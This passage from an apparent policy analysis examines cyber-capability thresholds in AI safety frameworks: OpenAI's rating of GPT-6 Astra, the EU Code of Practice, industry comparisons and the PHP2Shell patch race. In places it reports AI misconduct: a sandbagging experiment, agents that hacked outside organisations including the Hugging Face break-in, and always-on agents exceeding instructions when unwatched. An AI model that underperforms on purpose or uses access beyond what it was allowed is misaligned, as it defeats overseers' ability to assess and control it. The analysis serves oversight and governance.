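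OpenAI had instructed Astra to sandbag, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra would do so on its own. But OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, which weakens any inability argument about a successor to Astra.

### Who decides

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had met it. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, appoints the Safety Advisory Group and can act without it. A committee of OpenAI's board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision, but no outside body has to agree.

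OpenAI chose its highest cyber rating for Astra even though Irregular, the outside tester, hadn't seen the model defeat a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to have underrated Astra's cyber capabilities to avoid restrictions, as a company in this position might.

The criticism applies more strongly to the safeguards. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding them sufficient, and it declared them sufficient on the same day it confirmed the rating. It published only a summary of the internal report behind that decision. The critic of the 2025 framework had already complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards at High, and the framework gave even less detail about Critical.

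Outside testing addressed only part of this criticism. In August OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. The system card reports one outside assessment of its hacking skill, by Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra's alignment and how easy it was to monitor, but had too little time to finish the monitoring tests in realistic agent tasks. Apollo had three days for its testing. These testers found problems that OpenAI's own tests had missed, which is a good reason to give them more time before the next release.

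### The promised new framework

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, when Astra might already have reached Critical. Two weeks later, it rated Astra using the 2025 conditions.

OpenAI said the new framework would combine its safeguards for training and deployment and better reflect what future models can do. Axios reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, also wanted to prepare for similar advances outside OpenAI. In a later policy post, OpenAI called for compatible international approaches to deciding when AI development should slow or stop.

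OpenAI's September publications describe new monitoring, security and alignment tests, but no new definition of Critical. On 22 September the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two smaller relatives of Astra, and rated both High under the existing system. It gave them the safeguards it had developed for the GPT-5.6 models rather than the stronger ones it had built for Astra. OpenAI therefore still relies on an inability argument at the Critical threshold, namely that these models can have weaker safeguards because they lack Astra's capabilities.

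A week later OpenAI added "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. These make the second pathway more important, because an agent that is always running has more chances to exceed its instructions when nobody is watching.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

A discovery announced on 5 December 2026 exposed a gap in the definition of Critical. OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) jointly reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

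An earlier sign of this ability came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use.

Neither condition for Critical mentions cryptography. The first concerns working exploits for particular systems, but a model could find a mathematical weakness without writing an exploit. The second concerns attacks on hardened targets, but a model could break a cipher without attacking any target. A broad reading of "novel strategies" might cover someone later using the weakness in an attack, but the model would already have made the dangerous discovery by then.

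Such a weakness could also do more damage than an ordinary zero-day. A software company can often fix a flaw in its own product within days, but a weakness in a shared cryptographic method affects everyone who uses it, and they all have to switch to another method. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, which they described as a large acceleration.

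The companies tested for this ability before release, so they noticed the danger despite the gap in the threshold. They told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies would not publish their methods, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reported that they were restricting access to the research.

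This is a sensible response to a discovery that might help attackers, but outsiders can't tell what rule, if any, the companies were following. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the government's involvement to "a secret regulatory regime". OpenAI could make its own response more predictable by adding a third condition to its Critical threshold, for models that can find serious weaknesses in widely used cryptography. It could publish that condition without revealing anything about the weaknesses.

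## Cyber offence under the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic left cyber out of its main safety policy, but it must address the subject in Europe because it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code requires signatories with highly advanced models to define measurable tiers of cyber capability, though the signatories decide where those tiers begin.

### From the AI Act to the Code

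The Code is one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm in the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. The experts who led drafting of the relevant part of the Code assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years.

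The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which covers systemic risk. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

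Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies, but the legal duties apply either way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

### What counts as cyber offence

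The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, harmful manipulation and cyber offence. It defines cyber offence as "risks from enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", and describes two ways a model could add to these risks.

| Wording in the Code | What it concerns | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | Who can attack | An amateur breaks into a water company with an agent's help |
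| "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations" | How much damage an attack does | A skilled gang finds a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use |
| "attack scaling", one of the Code's examples | How many attacks take place | The same gang attacks 500 companies at once instead of five |

The other examples are automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation and operational use. They seem to fall mainly under greater impact, though exploit generation also helps people who couldn't write their own exploits.

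This definition is broader than both AISI's inability template, which is about skill, and OpenAI's High threshold, which is mostly about scale. It doesn't explicitly include speeding up experts, but the wording on impact probably covers that, because an expert who finds flaws ten times faster will usually do more damage.

The words "large-scale sophisticated" could narrow the definition. A gang that used agents to try stolen passwords at ten thousand companies would be mounting a large-scale attack without much sophistication. Under the Code, signatories should resolve such doubts by considering the likelihood and severity of the harm, which suggests that they should count the password campaign as covered if it could do enough damage.

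### What a signatory has to do

A signatory starts by writing scenarios for how its model could lead to harm. For example, a gang might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software, then lock patient records in several countries. The signatory also gathers evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, forecasts and interviews with experts.

The company then defines risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Cyber offence is one of the four named risks, so a company can't use other criteria instead of tiers, as it can for other risks that tiers don't suit. It must also describe in advance which safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

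The signatory must add a safety margin, as Google does with its alert threshold. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model could improve after testing, that the tests might have missed some of its ability, and that people could get round its safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

The Code requires testers to match the tools and effort of the attackers in the scenario and to take precautions against sandbagging. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The signatory uses the results and its other evidence to estimate the probability and severity of harm.

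That estimate can be a number or a word. In the hospital scenario, a company might estimate a 1 to 3% chance per year of an attack that costs €1 billion to €5 billion. Multiplying the two low figures together, and then the two high ones, gives an expected harm of €10 million to €150 million a year. But the company could also satisfy the rule by calling the risk "moderate". The Code therefore doesn't settle the dispute over whether thresholds should be numerical.

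Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access and time. The company can skip this step if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, far fewer than the 20 days the Code gives as an example of adequate time.

It is also uncertain who counts as independent. The Code rules out evaluators who depend financially on the signatory, which could exclude a testing firm that earns much of its income from that company. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, held a workshop on the question and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

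The signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and assess the risk again, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which is due by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim one. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can examine more than the scores. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

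After release, the company must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of the model's role. For serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it has two days.

### Where an inability argument fits

The Model Report is the natural place for an inability argument, although the Code doesn't use that term. In the report, a company must justify its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and it could do so by arguing that its model can't do what the next tier describes. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, which are much like the defeaters in AISI's template. For example, a company might have to acknowledge that its argument would fail if attackers could afford ten times as many tokens as its testers used.

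A second kind of inability argument compares a new model with an accepted one. A company can treat the new model as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different scenario for harm, and has no known differences that would materially raise the risk. The new model then doesn't need outside evaluation for that risk.

This shortcut is sensible for a smaller version of an existing model, but it could fail badly if the benchmark is too easy. Cybench, for example, was too easy to show how much better Claude Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks to prevent this, so a company would need to keep replacing its benchmarks to use the shortcut honestly.

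The Code also exempts a model from its security rules if anyone can download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the exempted model. As downloadable models improve, the exemption will cover increasingly capable models.

### OpenAI's three tiers

For the EU, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as a public summary of the fuller document that the Code requires. The Framework has three cyber tiers.

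| Tier | What the model can do | Closest level in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with active operations that use known methods | None, since OpenAI dropped Low and Medium |
| 2 | Gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks | High |
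| 3 | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Critical |

Tier 1, the lowest tier, is broad. OpenAI's examples range from answering generic questions to helping with "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations". The attack on Change Healthcare cost billions of dollars but relied on familiar methods, so a model could give material help with a similar attack and still be in Tier 1. That is hard to reconcile with a framework that covers risks of $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

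Unlike High, Tier 2 specifies that small organisations receive the uplift. A model that mainly helped a large state hacking unit might therefore count as High without clearly reaching Tier 2. OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 also include technical novelty and consistent operation, which High doesn't explicitly require. These two qualities resemble the skills that OpenAI cited in late 2025 to argue that its models were below High.

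In the older framework, High and Critical each trigger a stated duty. In the public version of the newer one, OpenAI says only that it tailors its safeguards to the model's capability and planned release. The Code calls for a description of the safeguards at each tier, which OpenAI may have included in the version it gave the AI Office.

OpenAI's safety margin includes the "cannot rule out" rule that it applied to GPT-5.3-Codex. This rule handles inconclusive tests well but does less to address safeguards that fail after release, which the Code's margin is also supposed to cover.

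Tier 3, the top tier, uses almost the same words as Critical, so GPT-6 Astra has presumably reached it. Unless OpenAI has added a fourth tier, its published tiers no longer seem to meet the Code's requirement to include one that the model hasn't reached.

Google, another signatory, bases its single cyber critical capability level (CCL) on extra harm, while OpenAI's tiers list model capabilities. OpenAI's tiers are easier to test, but without published pass marks, outsiders can't tell whether either company's thresholds can be measured in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) assesses Google's and other companies' frameworks against the Code's rules on acceptable risk.

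### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself and require safeguards. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

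The AI Office used its milder powers first. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a European Commission spokesman told AI companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

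Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerns the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's concerns a model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

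The investigation may show whether the AI Act covers testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes it, but the Code commits signatories to managing risk throughout development. If the lawyers are right, a company could break that commitment during a test and the Commission could not fine it. This would be a serious gap for cyber risk, since the Hugging Face break-in began during a test.

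In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the European Commission promises criteria for outside evaluators and an EU centre for testing models, including their cyber capabilities, in 2027. It also promises a guide, due by the end of 2026, on how companies should give European defenders access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The guide will create no new obligations. None of these measures sets a common cyber threshold.

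### Whether companies should set the threshold

The best argument for leaving the threshold to companies is that a number in the law would soon be out of date. The 10²⁵ figure shows how this can happen, and cyber tests become outdated even faster. If the Code had set a Cybench score as its threshold in July 2025, that threshold would have been almost useless by the following spring. A company can revise its tiers much faster than the EU can revise a law, and it knows its own models better.

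The Code also limits this freedom. A company can't omit cyber, and it has to justify its tiers to the AI Office and record how and why it changes them. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Code turns the Act's broad requirements into concrete standards, and CSET considers the chapter far more demanding than the industry's existing practice.

But these rules mostly govern how a company reaches its decision, not how much risk is acceptable. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining unacceptable risk forces people to decide how much they will tolerate. Under the Code, each company makes that decision for everyone its model might harm, and has a commercial interest in tolerating more. Two companies could release equally dangerous models and put them in different tiers. Requiring a tier that the model hasn't reached doesn't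 prevent this, because a company can always add another one at the top.

The Code's rules against model theft describe one kind of attacker as a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure. The drafters could have used this group to define a cyber tier more specifically, for example as the point at which a model lets one amateur do the group's work.

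Because the Code leaves so much to companies, it also depends on a regulator that can challenge them. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the new enforcement team had 38 people. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI safety unit alone. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

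Companies are probably right to choose their own tests, but they have a much weaker claim to decide alone how much harm is acceptable. The AI Office could set a common minimum without writing a benchmark into law. It could give every signatory the same few cases, such as a model that lets a small gang repeat the Change Healthcare attack without supervision, and ask which tier each belongs in and what safeguards the company would apply. If one company put that model in its lowest tier and another refused to release it, the office would know which tiers to challenge first.

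## Why cyber thresholds differ and are hard to set

Some cyber thresholds concern what a novice could do with a model, others how many attacks the model makes possible, and others what the model could do alone. Because of these differences, companies that agreed on the facts would probably still give different answers if the AI Office asked them all to rate the same cases.

| Threshold | Whose capability it measures | What triggers it | What follows |
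|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's template, 2024 | A novice's | A score above an apprentice's on CTFs | The inability argument fails |
| Google DeepMind's CCL | Any attacker's, measured by added harm | Experts' judgement of test results | A safety case before general release |
| Google DeepMind's alert threshold | The same, with an earlier trigger | Results suggesting the CCL may be close | A closer assessment and a response plan |
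| OpenAI's High | Mainly the scale of operations | Canary thresholds on three benchmarks, or clearer proof | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI's Critical | The model's own, working alone | For GPT-6 Astra, mainly expert assessments on hardened software | Safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic's entry, October 2024 to February 2026 | Any attacker's, or the model's own | No stated test result | Nothing fixed, though Anthropic would consider a phased release |
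| EU Code of Practice | Novices' access, the impact of attacks, and their scale | Tiers that each company defines | The safeguards the company chose for that tier |

Only AISI's template uses a single measure. OpenAI's High threshold mostly concerns scale, but both of its examples involve automation, so in practice it also measures how well a model works without a person. Google DeepMind's CCL adds up the expected harm from every kind of help. Anthropic's entry covered models that "enhance or automate" attacks, which groups models that speed up experts with models that act autonomously.

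Mixing the measures is a problem because they call for different safeguards. A refusal may stop a novice who can't do the work any other way. Limits on automated use make it harder for a gang to attack hundreds of companies at once. Neither does much to stop an expert who needs one good answer about one program. If a company announces only that its model is rated High, outsiders can't tell which of these safeguards to worry about.

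### The industry's own comparison

The Frontier Model Forum compared its members' cyber thresholds in its February 2026 report and distinguished four kinds:

- **Compute thresholds** count the computing power used in training. They are the easiest to measure, but more computing doesn't always mean more risk.
- **Capability thresholds** describe what a model can do. They track risk better but are harder to test.
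- **Risk thresholds** set a limit on the likelihood or severity of harm. They measure the right thing, but nobody can estimate it reliably.
- **Outcome thresholds** describe a particular attack and ask how much the model contributes to it. Realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write.

The report suggests using computing power to decide which models need attention, then comparing those models with a reference model. Members use capability thresholds more than any other kind. The report classes Google DeepMind's CCL as a capability threshold, although "additional expected harm at severe scale" looks more like a risk threshold without a number.

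The Frontier Model Forum sees a consensus forming around two dangers: models that help non-experts carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks themselves. The wording it quotes from six companies is better evidence of consensus on the second danger than on the first. Only Microsoft mentions low-skilled attackers. Amazon's threshold refers to a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, and the other four don't specify an attacker.

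Microsoft also mixes its measures. A model reaches Microsoft's highest level by either helping a low-skilled person exploit major vulnerabilities or enabling a well-funded expert to attack hardened targets in new ways. Meta instead bases its thresholds on outcomes, including the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network and widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

According to the report, the companies describe uplift with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" but haven't agreed on what those words mean. Several refer to well-protected targets, but there is little agreement on what counts as good protection. It is also unclear whether making a thousand novices slightly better should count for as much as enabling one attacker to carry out an enormous attack.

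The Frontier Model Forum also found that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled attackers, such as state hacking units. It suggests that these attackers may gain less from AI in the short term. That is doubtful, because experienced teams gained most from AI agents in one competition, and Claude did most of the work in an espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state.

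The comparison went out of date quickly. It includes Anthropic's cyber entry, which Anthropic dropped from its policy 11 days after the report's date.

### Trials with people

An uplift threshold is based on how much better people do with a model, and the most direct way to measure this is to test people with and without one. RAND's trial is still the best of this kind. It found an 18-point gain among novices on the easiest attack chain, but the effects it measured were generally not statistically significant.

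The models may still have helped. In a hypothetical trial, 40 novices have access to a model and 40 don't, and the completion rate is 48% with the model and 30% without it. A standard 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +39 percentage points, which includes zero, so the result isn't statistically significant. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect that would worry a regulator, so a developer shouldn't treat a non-significant result as evidence of inability.

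Aguirre and colleagues also measured speed. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technically trained participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed, so if AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly, the speedup would look smaller than it was.

Novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to help more by giving people basic skills or the motivation to continue than by assisting with every step. A developer that tests only the stages that take experts the most effort could miss this uplift, since novices may struggle most with getting started.

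The other recent studies are less useful for setting thresholds. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared CTF work with and without an AI tool, but it centred on a single novice and began in late 2024. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave an AI assistant to all 41 people it recruited at a live competition, and ran autonomous agents on the same new challenges. It can therefore compare assisted people with agents, but it can't measure how much the assistant helped.

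RAND's trial provides evidence for the novice measure and a little about speed among people with some training. It included no experts and didn't ask anyone to attack many targets, so it provides no evidence about the scale of operations, the main focus of OpenAI's High threshold. Meta's 2024 trial included experts, but they could use the model for only an hour.

Researchers could measure scale with a similar design. They could give two groups of equally skilled operators the same twenty practice networks, let only one group use agents, and count how many networks each group broke into in a week. This would be expensive, and the result might not stay useful for long. Sperisen and colleagues soon had an AI agent solve even the challenges that people with chatbots had mostly failed to solve in eight hours.

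### The same skills defend and attack

Engineers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of their research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several mistakes, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An attacker with the same models could have searched for the same mistake, so a test of how well a model finds such mistakes can't show whether releasing the model would do more good than harm.

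Models can help less skilled defenders too. Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, tested 58 people on defensive tasks. With a model's help, the 34 who sorted emails flagged fewer harmless ones as phishing, and the 24 who looked for intrusions missed fewer. A threshold based only on uplift to attackers leaves out this benefit.

The benefit to defenders is spread unevenly, so subtracting it doesn't fully solve the problem. AISI has a security team that can act on what a model finds, but many of the volunteers and small charities that maintain widely used software don't. They may get more accurate bug reports than they can handle.

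### What a score depends on

A model's score also reflects the tools and budget it had. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have no standard way to elicit a model's full ability, which makes their results hard to compare.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours. By AISI's estimates, the best models would be below the threshold with a small token budget and above it with a large one. The company would also have to choose a success rate. AISI uses 80%, while The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that uses 50%. At a 50% success rate and with two million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex could do tasks that take experts about three hours.

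Even one institute's results for one model can differ. AISI first reported a 73% success rate for Claude Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* cites an AISI comparison that puts it at 68.6%. AISI may have changed the tasks or the number of attempts. Both figures describe a very capable model, but a 70% threshold would fall between them.

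Tests also become less informative when models reach the maximum score, as they did on OpenAI's CTFs, or learn published solutions during training. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one AI model build on progress that a different model had already made on a target. This saved time and money, but it would make the later model look more capable than it was. Real attackers could also build on earlier progress against a system that its owners had only partly repaired.

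The easiest tests to run leave out defenders. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including them, but warn that such tests are much more complex and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. A model that always beats a school's IT department might never beat a bank's security team. A company therefore has to decide which defenders matter before it can use the results to assess whether a model has reached a threshold.

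### Severe harm and ordinary crime

The point at which cyber harm becomes severe is hard to define because criminals already do a great deal of smaller harm with the same techniques. A gang that locks one hospital's records may use the same skills and the same model as a gang that locks the records of two hundred. At IBM's average of $4.99 million per data breach, about 200 breaches would cost $1 billion, the figure in California's law.

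Many useful models would exceed a capability threshold low enough to cover ordinary crime, while a threshold restricted to spectacular attacks would miss a model that makes every common crime slightly more profitable. Meta's fraud threshold is a reasonable attempt to deal with the second problem because it is based on the total damage from many scams. However, a developer can't measure that total before release, and afterwards it would be hard to tell how much of the damage its model caused.

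### The race to patch PHP

The same capability can also become more or less dangerous as defences change. PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, was a good example in October 2026.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because exploiting them seemed impossible. According to *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026), the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol in early August 2026 to find a way to take over machines running PHP. A small group then spent about ten weeks secretly preparing a fix, which changed about 200 files.

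Details began to leak the day before the official release on 21 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. Some attackers may have known earlier. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

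By 22 October, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions and only about a million had the fix, according to figures in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026). Yet the feared wave of break-ins didn't come. Most exploits in circulation worked only in the laboratory. On normally configured systems, they failed against a standard defence that randomises where a program keeps its data in memory. That defence was only a temporary obstacle, because one security firm had already found a way past it.

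Few successful attacks were confirmed at first. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one firm had counted at least six. Another firm, Dream, described a campaign that compromised 24 firewalls, most of them on 23 and 24 October, and attributed it to a Chinese group. The attackers had narrowed about 19,000 firewalls down to 240 and written their own version of the exploit. They had also used AI models, though the report doesn't establish how much these helped.

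If OpenAI had measured Sol's ability to exploit these flaws in August and again in November, the score might have been the same even though the risk had changed. The patches reduced the number of vulnerable servers but also showed attackers where the flaws were. If the number of unpatched servers halves but ten times as many attackers have a working exploit, we would expect about five times as many break-ins. Servers running PHP 8.1 or older are at greater risk because those versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

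Meta is unusual in making defenders' speed part of a threshold. Its threshold covers models that can find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". The concern is reasonable, but this criterion means a model can cross the threshold because a volunteer project has fallen behind on patching. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, is getting more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

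The episode also shows how much a model can do between two thresholds. OpenAI had rated Sol High, not Critical. Critical's first condition requires a model to work without human intervention, but Calif's experts were using Sol as a tool. The flaws also may not have been zero-days, if PHP's maintainers already knew about the bugs and thought them harmless. A threshold that covers only autonomous models or newly discovered flaws could miss a model that helps experts turn a neglected bug into a way to attack most of the web.

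Uplift thresholds also shift over time, because they compare a model with whatever else is available. Amazon's requires material uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Downloadable models trail closed ones by only a few months, so a model that would give attackers a large advantage if released in January might give them almost none if released in August, but only because they would already have something just as dangerous.

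The limited damage from the PHP flaws is a poor guide to how dangerous such capabilities are. In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted, but the damage depended on a secret that was mostly kept, a defence that happened to hold for a while, and how quickly large hosting companies installed the fix. The same capability could do far more damage next time.

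### Whether frequent revision is enough

One response is to accept vague thresholds and revise them often. The Frontier Model Forum leans towards this approach, accepting that developers have to use judgement about words such as "significant" and recommending regular updates to threat models and further refinement of thresholds. There is a good case for this. Between November 2025 and February 2026, AISI sharply shortened its estimate of how long cyber capability takes to double. A precise threshold based on the earlier estimate would soon have needed rewriting, while a phrase such as "removes existing bottlenecks" can still apply after many changes in the tests.

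A company that can revise its threshold can also raise or remove it to release a model that would otherwise reach it. Google DeepMind can move its alert threshold after a model has passed it. Anthropic's cyber entry disappeared on the day its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a model that seems to fit the entry's description. Both companies may have acted in good faith. People who have spent months building a model will find it easy to believe, sometimes correctly, that the old threshold was badly calibrated.

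Vague wording makes this worse. Anyone can see that changing a limit from 70% to 80% loosens it, but it is much harder to judge a change from "ten times cheaper" to "additional expected harm", which Google DeepMind in effect made.

Companies could revise thresholds often without this problem if each new version applied only to models they hadn't started testing. They could also rate the next model under both versions, so that outsiders could see the effect of the change. This would take little extra work, since the company would already have the test results. OpenAI came close to following the first rule when it rated GPT-6 Astra under its 2025 conditions, although it was already rewriting its framework.
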